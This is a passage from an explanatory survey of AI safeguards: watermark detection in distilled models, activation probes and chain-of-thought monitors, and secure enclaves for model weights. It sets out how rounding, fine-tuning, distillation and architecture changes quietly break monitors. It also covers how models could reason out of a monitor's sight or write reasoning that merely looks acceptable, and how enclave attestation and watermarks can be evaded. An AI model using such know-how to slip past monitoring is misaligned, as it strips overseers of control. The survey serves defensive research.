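If $M$ is the number of decoy keys and $m$ of them match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is $(m+1)/(M+1)$. With 999 decoys, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first if the suspect model never learned from the teacher.

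Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models from 24 starting models on watermarked mathematical reasoning. At a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, the new test detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and the older test detected 29 percent. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the rates fell to 45 percent and 1.3 percent. Longer contexts recur less often, so a student has fewer chances to learn the preference that goes with each.

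A positive result looks fairly trustworthy, since the test flagged none of 50 control students trained only on unmarked text. A negative result proves little, because with the three-token watermark the test did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the training examples carried the mark. It detected more than 90 percent of students once 75 percent of the examples were marked. Detection also depended on the teacher. For one Qwen student, the test detected the watermark in 88 to 100 percent of cases with three of the teachers, but in only 30 percent when the teacher was gpt-oss-120b.

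The tester also has to guess which ability the copier wanted. Using the one-token watermark and a 1 percent false-positive rate, Chang and colleagues detected every student model trained on mathematics when they asked questions from the same collection used in training. They detected 74 percent with another set of difficult mathematics problems, 14 percent with school problems, 5 percent with code and 1 percent with general chat.

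Earlier work reported more success with small amounts of marked text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a tester who could only query the student could detect the trace when at least 10 percent of the training data carried the mark. The training method may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiments, small adapters left a much fainter trace than training all the weights. Chang and colleagues used adapters, and their detection rate rose from 16 percent with the smallest to 100 percent with large ones. So 10 percent isn't a general threshold, either as a minimum or as a guarantee of detection.

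Changing the student afterwards has much the same effect as changing a model with a built-in watermark. Rounding to eight bits and pruning a tenth of the weights lowered detection by at most 3 points. Reinforcement learning on unmarked problems left the trace detectable, while further training on other people's text substantially weakened it. With the one-token watermark, rounding to four-bit integers cut detection at the strictest setting from 100 to 31 percent, but also cut the student's score on school mathematics from 71 to 50 percent.

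A trace can pass to a student with a different architecture. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark built into the weights of models that, like gpt-oss, route each token to a few experts. The researchers used text from two of these watermarked models to train a Llama model that has no experts. Their detector flagged 79 and 81 percent of the students' texts, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 percent for students of unmarked teachers. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a trace can also pass through an evaluator's scores to a student that never sees the evaluator's text.

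This makes it harder to tell who wrote a particular text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) points out that a detected watermark may mean that the marked model wrote the text, that a student model inherited the pattern, or that someone forged it. It also cites 2025 work in which researchers removed watermark traces during distillation, so someone who copies a model carefully may leave no detectable watermark.

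### Fingerprints, signed files and EU rules

A watermark helps identify the source of a text, while a *fingerprint* identifies a model, for example by its characteristic answers to a chosen set of questions. A fingerprint can work even if the developer added nothing to the model. Related statistical tests can check which model a hosting company is really serving. Further training can also change a fingerprint, since it changes the answers. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content instead uses "fingerprint" to mean a provider's records of its own outputs, which the provider can compare with a text or image of doubtful origin.

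Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that anyone can check. Anthropic attaches these notes to images Claude produces, using an industry standard called C2PA. The signature is either valid or not, so checking it requires no statistics, and altering the note invalidates the signature. But the note is separate from the content, so a file without one could have come from anywhere, and ordinary text has nowhere to put it. The signature depends on a private key, and changing the weights doesn't affect it. A developer can't safely include that key with a model that people run at home, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes an exception to its key-security rules for such cases.

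Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers of generative AI systems, including open-source ones, to mark their output, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), this duty does not apply to developers who release only a model and not a complete system, though the guidelines encourage them to build in a mark. The first draft of the code of practice went further, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), by suggesting that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training.

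## Monitoring: what each kind of monitor needs from the implementation

A *monitor* is a check that runs alongside a model and looks for signs of misuse or dangerous behaviour, so that someone can block a reply or investigate an account. Some monitors read the model's prompts and replies, some read the reasoning it writes before answering, some read its activations, and some search the service's logs for patterns across many requests. Monitors that read activations depend most on how the model is implemented.

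| The monitor reads | What has to stay fixed | After rounding | After a change of architecture | When someone else runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | The monitor itself, and the kind of text it judges | Usually still works | Usually still works | Works only if the new operator installs it |
| Written reasoning | The model's need to reason in text, and access to that text | Probably still works | May have nothing to read | The new operator can hide the reasoning or switch it off |
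| Activations | Access to them, their coordinate system and the threshold | Usually still ranks prompts well, but the threshold needs checking | Needs a new or translated probe | Needs software that exposes activations |
| Logs | The service's accounts and records | No effect | No effect | The original company sees nothing |

### Monitors that read text or logs

Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify prompts and replies, is a typical text monitor. It needs only the text, so an operator can round the monitored model's weights, or replace that model, and keep the same monitor. But it can't detect anything that doesn't appear in the text.

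The monitor is often a model too, and someone may quantize it to save money. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested small models on routine jobs inside an AI agent's software, such as approving commands. A 4-billion-weight model wrongly approved about 41 percent of dangerous commands at 16 bits and 89 percent after AWQ rounding. However, its AUROC fell only from 0.895 to 0.830. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rounded model could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well, but it drew the line between them in the wrong place. (It was already unfit for the job before rounding.)

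Searching logs can reveal patterns that no single exchange would show. For example, the exchanges that Anthropic blamed for the copying of Claude were spread over thousands of accounts, and many would presumably have looked like ordinary coding requests on their own. This kind of monitoring relies on the company's own records, so it keeps working after any change to the weights or chips but stops when people download a model and run it themselves.

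### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations, and the simplest kind is linear. An engineer picks a layer, records the activation vector $h$ for a few hundred labelled prompts, and fits a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The monitor flags a prompt when $s$ reaches a threshold $T$. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model $h$ has 4,096 numbers, so calculating the score takes far less work than running a second language model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that the score depends only on the part of $h$ that lies along $w$. Activations can move any distance at right angles to $w$ without changing it.

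A probe needs access to $h$. Companies that sell access to a model normally return only text, so an outside auditor can't use a probe without the company's help. Even with open weights, the inference engine has to expose intermediate values such as $h$, and an engine built for speed may not.

The probe also needs the activations to keep the same coordinate system. Suppose a prompt gives $h = (3, 1)$, and the probe has $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, so the score is 2. An engineer could swap the two coordinates and reorder the connected weights to match, without changing any of the model's outputs. The same prompt would then give $h = (1, 3)$ and a score of −2. More generally, a new version of the model might rotate its activations by a matrix $R$ and undo the rotation in later weights. Rotating the probe as well would restore the score, since

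$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h,$$

but only someone who knows $R$ can do that. Some quantization methods rotate activations on purpose, because this spreads out unusually large values that would otherwise round badly.

Finally, the threshold has to suit the current scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator sets $T = 2.33$ to flag 1 percent of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1, the ranking of prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but the monitor now flags 9 percent of harmless prompts. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the monitor flags only 0.04 percent of harmless prompts and misses more harmful ones.

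There is little public evidence about probes in deployed products. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a statement by Kramár and colleagues that their research informed the misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The statement doesn't cover how well those probes worked after Google updated the model, and the published tests of updates use open-weight models.

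### Probes on rounded, fine-tuned and distilled models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and then applied them unchanged to altered versions. The probes checked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are unsafe rather than just alarmingly worded.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
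|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to eight bits or NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Rounding with GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Rounding weights and activations to eight bits | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, with adapters merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters on a four-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

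Rounding did little damage, probably because quantization methods, unlike fine-tuning, are designed to preserve what each layer computes. Merging the adapters into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning came from the training rather than from how the engine applied the adapters.

The information was usually still in the activations after fine-tuning, but in a different place. When Duan trained new probes on the altered models, they recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. An easier repair, which requires no labelled prompts, is to run the same text through both versions of the model, fit a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and apply the old probe to $Ah$. This repaired all 111 damaged probes Duan tried it on, though a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70.

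Another approach does not depend on the coordinate system. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, which stay the same when all the activations are rotated together. Ordinary probes got worse after fine-tuning on refusals, though not after rounding alone. On a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, probes with one shared set of references kept their average loss below 0.05 in every setting. A variant with local references also helped on that model but did worse than ordinary probes on a 7-billion-weight one.

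Tsatsos reached a more optimistic conclusion about fine-tuning and distillation. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into the same base. The test prompts came from XSTest, in which harmless questions use alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

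A rotation of 35 degrees alone should leave a probe with $\cos 35°$, or 82 percent, of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. In the distilled models, the old probes kept between 88 and 98 percent. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. These distilled models all started from the weights of the model the probe was trained on, so the results may not hold for one that starts from random weights.

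On another set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of requests that sounded harmful but were not, so they were not detecting only harm. Their AUROC on that set was as little as 0.03 higher than that of a text-only classifier. If a probe responds mostly to alarming words, a simple text monitor might work about as well, and it would be much easier to move between models.

The task may explain part of the disagreement with Duan. Duan also used XSTest for one of the four probes, and only 8 percent of those probes lost 0.05 or more, compared with 57 percent of the probes for personal information. But *Relative Representations* found clear losses on XSTest, so the task can't be the whole explanation. Token position might matter too. Duan read activations at the last token, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight. Shire and Kim averaged over many more tokens and found only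 tiny changes in AUROC at the layers they selected. In their second set of tests, they read the last position and one probe lost almost 0.05, but they had also chosen the layer again.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Shire and Kim tested whether a probe's old threshold still works after a public update, such as the change from a base model to its chat version. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then changed the model. In 10 of 18 cases the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

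In the worst case, the probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent when Mistral 7B became a chat model. A service with a million harmless requests a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. This drop would be harder to notice, since operators get complaints about false alarms but not about missed harmful prompts.

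Moving one Mistral model from an NVIDIA V100 to an A100 slightly changed the activations in 16 of 17 layers, but changed the probes' false-alarm rate by less than 0.3 percent of its value. Rounding differences between chips appear negligible for probes like these.

Safety training can disrupt a safety probe more than other training does. At the worst-affected layer, 25 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions produced 1.6 times the intended false-alarm rate, while 25 steps on one set of safety data produced 21 times that rate. Shire and Kim suggest that the safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They trained each version only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

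Resetting the threshold is easy if the operator has kept the original harmless prompts. Running 1,000 of them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold brought false alarms to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target on average. The reset doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the Mistral case with the most false alarms, the probe caught 39.6 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 percent after the reset.

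*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) uses artificial data to show why resetting the threshold sometimes isn't enough. A new threshold recovered 91 percent of the lost accuracy when every score moved by the same large amount, but only 17 to 37 percent when the signal weakened relative to the noise. An engineer can tell these two problems apart by plotting each prompt's new score against its old one. A uniform shift moves the whole line up or down, while a weaker signal makes it flatter.

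These threshold tests didn't include quantization, and Duan's quantization tests didn't measure false alarms at the old threshold. Varshney notes that some quantization methods add a constant offset to parts of the activations, which could shift the scores without changing their order. A good AUROC after quantization therefore doesn't justify keeping the old threshold.

### When the signal survives and the refusals don't

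A probe that still works on a quantized model doesn't show that the model still refuses. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, the refusal direction kept a high cosine similarity with the original model's even where refusals had collapsed. Kadadekar also measured how uncertain each copy was about the first word of its reply and how its confidence had changed, but found no clear difference between the copies that had lost refusals and the rest.

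The probe could still protect an operator who blocks every request it flags, because it can recognise a harmful request whether or not the model would refuse. But treating a stable direction as evidence of refusal would badly mislead an operator.

Varshney adds that a high cosine doesn't even establish that the direction stayed the same. Researchers estimate the direction as the difference between the average activations for $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts, so two estimates from different prompts will differ even in the same model. If $d$ is the number of activations and $\rho$ is the distance between the two averages, in units of the typical spread of a single activation, then estimates from two halves of the prompts have an expected cosine of about

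$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

For one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, $\rho$ was 61.3 and $d$ was 1,536. With 256 prompts of each kind, $\kappa$ is about 627 and the expected cosine is 0.994. With 89 of each, the expected cosine is 0.982. Using 89 of each, Varshney found a cosine of 0.9999 between the original model's direction and an eight-bit copy's, and 0.965 for a four-bit copy. The choice of prompts can't explain a cosine as low as the four-bit copy's, so the direction itself had rotated, by about 15 degrees. That rotation would still preserve 96 percent of any movement along the old direction, so it seems too small to account for Kadadekar's worst losses.

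Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, compared internal signs of danger with behaviour at three levels of precision. Before a model writes any of its reply, their method estimates which words its activations make it likely to use later. They counted how many of the top 100 words at each layer were on a list of 170 safety-related words, such as words for risk or illegality. They did this for 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless requests with alarming wording. Their score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a forbidden request produces a higher count than a harmless one.

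| Model | SafetyAUC, 16 bits | SafetyAUC, four bits | Harmful replies, 16 bits | Harmful replies, four bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |
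| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |

At eight bits, SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011 in any model. At four bits, it fell most in the smallest model. In three Qwen models, words associated with compliance also became relatively more common on forbidden requests. But none of the six models gave more harmful replies at four bits, and the smallest gave slightly fewer. Prosvirnin and colleagues' own behavioural results therefore don't support their claim that increased compliance is the main weakness of quantized models.

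In Kadadekar's copies, refusals fell while the internal signal stayed stable, and in the smallest Qwen model the signal weakened but harmful replies did not increase. Even at full precision, Gemma and Qwen3 8B had almost the same SafetyAUC, but Qwen gave harmful replies three times as often. The model with extra safety training appears to give them even more often, though the automatic grader may have misclassified its offers of safer alternatives as harmful help. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing their test does not certify a model as safe, and that models that pass should then undergo behavioural tests.

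Other changes can remove the signal itself. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examined ICAE, a method that saves computation by replacing a long prompt with a short series of learned vectors. Harmful prompts that had strongly activated the refusal direction no longer did after compression, and at most layers they looked like prompts the model would answer. A probe that reads this direction would probably miss the same harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. An operator who starts compressing prompts therefore has to retest both the probe and the model's refusals, even though the compressed prompt keeps most of the original meaning.

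### Whether an explanation carries over to another architecture

Some researchers make a broader criticism of monitors based on *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network by finding its working parts and testing what each one does. They argue that such monitors rely on the assumptions that the internal structure of AI systems will stay much the same as the systems improve and that it reliably predicts behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, so an explanation may fail when developers change the substrate.

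Their example is *self-repair*. To find out what a part of a network does, researchers often remove it and measure how much the output changes. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed a layer of a 7-billion-weight model, later layers typically made up for about 70 percent of the loss. A researcher who looked only at the final output could wrongly conclude that the removed layer hardly mattered.

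Part of the repair comes from normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size and is often left out of model diagrams. Suppose the activations have a component of 6 towards the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction, so their length is 10. Dividing by the length gives 0.6 towards the answer. Now remove an attention head that contributed 2 of the 6. Dividing by the old length would give 0.4, but the length has also shrunk, to $\sqrt{4^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.9$, so the result is 0.45. Normalization has made up for about a quarter of the loss without any other part of the network responding to the removal.

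Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimated that this effect accounts for around 30 percent of self-repair after attention heads are removed from a small Pythia model. They measured it only on the tokens where each head mattered most, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. The same head might look more important in a network that normalizes differently, so an engineer who uses removal tests to choose which parts to monitor could choose differently.

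The criticism also applies when only the software around the model changes. An agent may keep its plans in a file and read back one step at a time. A probe trained to detect planning in a single long reply might then find very little, because much of the plan is outside the model's activations.

One reply is that researchers can adapt their tools. Mamba, for example, is a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Ali and colleagues (2024) showed that its calculation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, and used this to adapt tools made for transformers. The critics accept such cases but point out that each one takes new research, so developers could adopt a new architecture before anyone has worked out how to monitor it.

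Another reply is that networks trained on similar data may represent things in similar ways, so a probe could be translated from one to another. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested this on 30 pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families, using unlabelled neutral text to match their activations. Probes for properties of the input transferred with better-than-chance accuracy. Mean-shift probes, a simple type with no settings to tune, transferred best. More flexible mappings between models' activations fitted the neutral text more closely but didn't make the probes transfer better. So even if two models have similar representations overall, the direction a monitor needs may not carry over well.

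These results support a limited form of convergence. The models came from different developers, but all are transformers, so the tests don't show whether the results would hold for a very different design. Two models can also look alike at one level of detail and different at another, as the dispute over the Clock and Pizza networks showed. The evidence is much stronger for closely related models, where old probes often still rank prompts well. The critics are right that a finding about one model's internals doesn't guarantee the same for another, but it can be a good starting point for building and testing a new probe.

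### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of a harmful plan. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research organisations called this kind of monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Part of their argument depends on the transformer architecture.

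In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. Attention lets a layer use results from earlier tokens, but only from the layers below it. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. The 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b therefore limit how many steps it can carry out in sequence without writing anything down. For a long enough calculation, the model has to use its text as working memory, which a monitor can read.

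The argument doesn't cover easy tasks, which the model can do without writing anything. It also doesn't guarantee that the writing will be clear or complete. Further training could lead a model to use a shorthand that people can't follow, or to write reasoning that looks acceptable to whoever scores it.

A change of architecture could let a model reason without writing text. Hao and colleagues (2024) built a system called Coconut that feeds a model's final activations back in as its next input, without choosing a token. It can carry out many steps this way, leaving nothing for a text monitor to read. A probe could still read the activations, but someone would first have to find out what they mean.

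Rounding the weights doesn't change the number of layers or the way tokens feed back into the model, so a quantized copy needs to write out long calculations just as the original does. A distilled student with fewer layers may need to write more than its teacher to solve the same problem. It may also have learned to imitate the style of the teacher's reasoning without relying on that reasoning in the same way, so a monitor tested on the teacher needs testing on the student too.

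OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length. It also found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. An operator who lowers the reasoning limit to save money may therefore weaken the monitor without changing the weights. Some operators switch reasoning off entirely. Others show customers only a summary of it, so only the operator can monitor the full text.

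## Secure enclaves and the protection of weights

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and monitors, so keeping the weights secret is a safety measure as well as a commercial one. The weights are hardest to keep secret while the model is running. Encryption protects a file on a disk or a network, but a chip needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

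A *secure enclave* is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Engineers also call it a *trusted execution environment*, and call the general approach *confidential computing*. An enclave can stop the operator from reading a model's weights, and it can prove remotely which program it is running. Both abilities come from the chip and the associated cryptographic keys, so a copy of the weights doesn't have them.

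### From a key in the chip to a running model

Three parties usually have something at stake: the owner of the model, the user who sends it messages, and the company whose machines do the work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which none of them has to trust the others with its secrets. With the details that Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give for NVIDIA's chips, it works like this:

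1. **A key in the chip.** NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each GPU during manufacture. Others can check signatures made with this key, but they can't make such signatures themselves.
2. **Measured start-up.** The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The machine also computes a *hash* of the software it loads, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one byte. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
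3. **Attestation.** The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs a statement that contains the measurement and the new public key.
4. **Key release.** The model's owner has stored the weights in encrypted form. A key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved program. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
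5. **Inference.** The enclave decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model. The operating system can't read this memory, and debugging tools are switched off.

In symbols, let $K$ be the key that decrypts the weights, $m$ the measurement, $p$ the enclave's fresh public key and $s$ the secret key in the hardware. The exchange is

$$\text{enclave} \to \text{server: } m,\ p,\ \text{Sign}_s(m, p) \qquad\quad \text{server} \to \text{enclave: } \text{Encrypt}_p(K).$$

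Anyone on the network can copy both messages, but only the enclave has the private half of $p$, so nobody else can extract $K$.

The program inside the enclave contains no secrets, so all three parties can inspect its source code. They also need to know that the running program came from that source. With a *reproducible build*, each party compiles the source separately and checks that it gets the same file, bit for bit.

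A large model needs a GPU as well as an ordinary processor, so the protected area has to cover both. NVIDIA's system works only with processors that have an enclave, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other, and a service described by Intel (2026) can check the attestations of both in one step.

The protection varies between generations of hardware. When a customer uses eight of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs together, the traffic between them is unencrypted, but the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. Moving a model from Blackwell to Hopper would probably leave its answers much the same, apart from small rounding differences, but would expose more of its internal data to anyone who could tap the connections.

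### What the signature covers

A valid attestation shows that a particular program started on a genuine chip. If the hardware works as designed, the attestation also shows that the operator could not read the data the program was handling. It does not show how the model behaves.

An enclave's measurement may not identify the model running inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose enclave program that can load many models, so that the program rarely needs to change. The measurement then covers this loader but not the weights. A developer could replace the original weights with a four-bit copy that had lost most of its refusals, and the attestation would look the same. The loader could also hash the weights and include the hash in the attestation. This would reveal the replacement, but someone would still have to test the two sets of weights to find out which one refuses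 harmful requests.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other things that its system does not protect against, including a malicious program supplied by the model's owner, flaws in the approved program, an application that logs users' messages, and a corrupt administrator of the key server. The operator can still switch the machine off.

Even with attestation, a user may not know which machine they have reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that, with a common way of combining attestation and an encrypted connection, a user could verify a legitimate server and still send data to a malicious one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected several products, including the system Meta uses for AI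 features in WhatsApp.

An enclave can enforce a safeguard if the developer builds it into the approved program. For example, the program might pass every reply through a filter. If an operator removes the filter, the program's measurement changes, so the key server doesn't release the key and the altered program can't decrypt the weights. Training methods have not produced a model that becomes unusable when its refusals are removed. The filter still has to work well, and the owner has to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws. The protection fails completely if anyone obtains the unencrypted weights.

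### Weights and users need different protection

People often speak of an enclave as protecting "the model", but there are three separate things it might protect.

| What it protects | Against whom | What the enclave has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of the weights | The operator, customers and thieves | Get the key only after attestation, and never output the weights |
| Integrity of the weights | Anyone who might alter or replace them | Check the weights against a known hash before using them |
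| Privacy of user data | The operator and the model's owner | Receive messages that only the enclave can decrypt, and keep no record of them |

A system can keep a model's weights secret without keeping users' messages private, and vice versa. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts a user's message before passing it to the enclave, so the provider can read the message but not the weights. With an open-weight model, the weights are already public, but users may still want privacy. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed mainly to protect users, in which the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself should all be unable to read a customer's prompts and replies.

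Whether encryption can protect the integrity of a model's weights depends on who might alter them. The encryption NVIDIA uses between its chips attaches a tag to each message, and the receiver rejects the message if anyone without the key has altered it. The same technique could protect a file of weights from a thief or a dishonest operator. It would not protect users from the model's owner, who has the key and can encrypt a different set of weights.

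Privacy can also make misuse harder to detect. A monitor inside the enclave can still read each message and block a harmful reply. But if the system keeps no records, nobody can later search for patterns across accounts. A developer could let the enclave report some statistics, but users would have to trust that these didn't reveal too much.

The author of *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that one set of protections can serve both purposes, because someone who wants to steal the weights has to break the same barrier that protects users' queries. This is true of a single machine, but a large service has many. Suppose 10,000 servers each hold the whole model, and an attacker breaks into one of them. If the attacker can't steer a particular user's requests to that server, about 0.01 percent of requests are exposed. All of the weights are exposed, because every server has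 the same ones. If each server has an independent chance $q$ of being compromised, the weights stay secret with probability

$$(1-q)^{10{,}000}.$$

With $q$ at one in 10,000, that is only 37 percent, although the average user's risk is tiny. Splitting a model across several servers would help somewhat, since a thief would then have to compromise a server holding each part. Even so, hardware security that is adequate for users may be inadequate for the weights.

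### Apple's guarantees on other companies' chips

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design, which is meant mainly to protect users and has five requirements. One is stateless computation, which means that Apple's servers may use personal data only to answer the request, may not keep it afterwards, and may not show it to anyone else, including Apple's staff. The others are guarantees that the system can enforce technically, no privileged access while it is running, no way to target a particular user, and software that outsiders can inspect. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Apple devices communicate only with servers whose software appears in a public log.

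Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment, praised the rule against targeting, partly because it limits the damage from leaky hardware. But it cautioned that enclaves and attestation give users only limited guarantees here, since Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A signature from Apple's chip is good evidence that no outsider has tampered with the system, but weaker evidence that Apple hasn't.

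In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and a Google security chip called Titan. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements are the same. Almost everything that enforces them is different, so Apple had to reimplement the guarantees and build a good deal to support them. It keeps a permanent, verifiable record of every piece of Google hardware in the system, to make tampering in the supply chain harder. Components that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate protected machine that receives no outside input.

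Requiring two vendors partly addresses the criticism from Trail of Bits, because no single company's key is enough for those components. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. The full set of protections was not in place from the start, and Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview.

### How much security the weights need

Whether an enclave is secure enough depends on who might want the weights. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. According to *Security*, a talk on data-centre security, systems at SL1 can defend themselves only against amateurs, SL3 concerns cybercrime groups and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that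 is a priority target of a nation-state.

The RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for SL4 and SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three requirements for confidential computing. The enclave must protect against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created and stored inside the enclave, and the code must be audited and signed in advance.

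The requirement about the key rules out the most convenient design, in which a cloud company's ordinary key service holds the key. A thief who takes over the model owner's administrator account could then change the rules for who may decrypt the weights, and steal them even if the enclave works perfectly. Keeping the key inside the enclave removes this risk but makes the system harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

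Ordinary training leaves unencrypted copies of the weights on the developer's own machines, outside any enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying these copies once the encrypted version is ready or doing the final training inside an enclave, so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights.

Two publications in 2026 extended the framework. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind a model, listing 44 ways to attack them and defining five levels of its own. This knowledge is much harder to protect than weights, which form a file that an enclave can hold. An insight may be spread across code, documents and people's memories,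 and someone can pass it on in a short conversation.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

Researchers defeated several enclave protections in 2025 and 2026 by gaining physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academics from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that affected Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP (a later version of SEV) on current servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the enclave in the processor beside them, so AI workloads could run without enclave protection. Two other attacks made public that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected servers with an older type of memory.

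Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and keeps its earlier position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. For another flaw that required physical access, however, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

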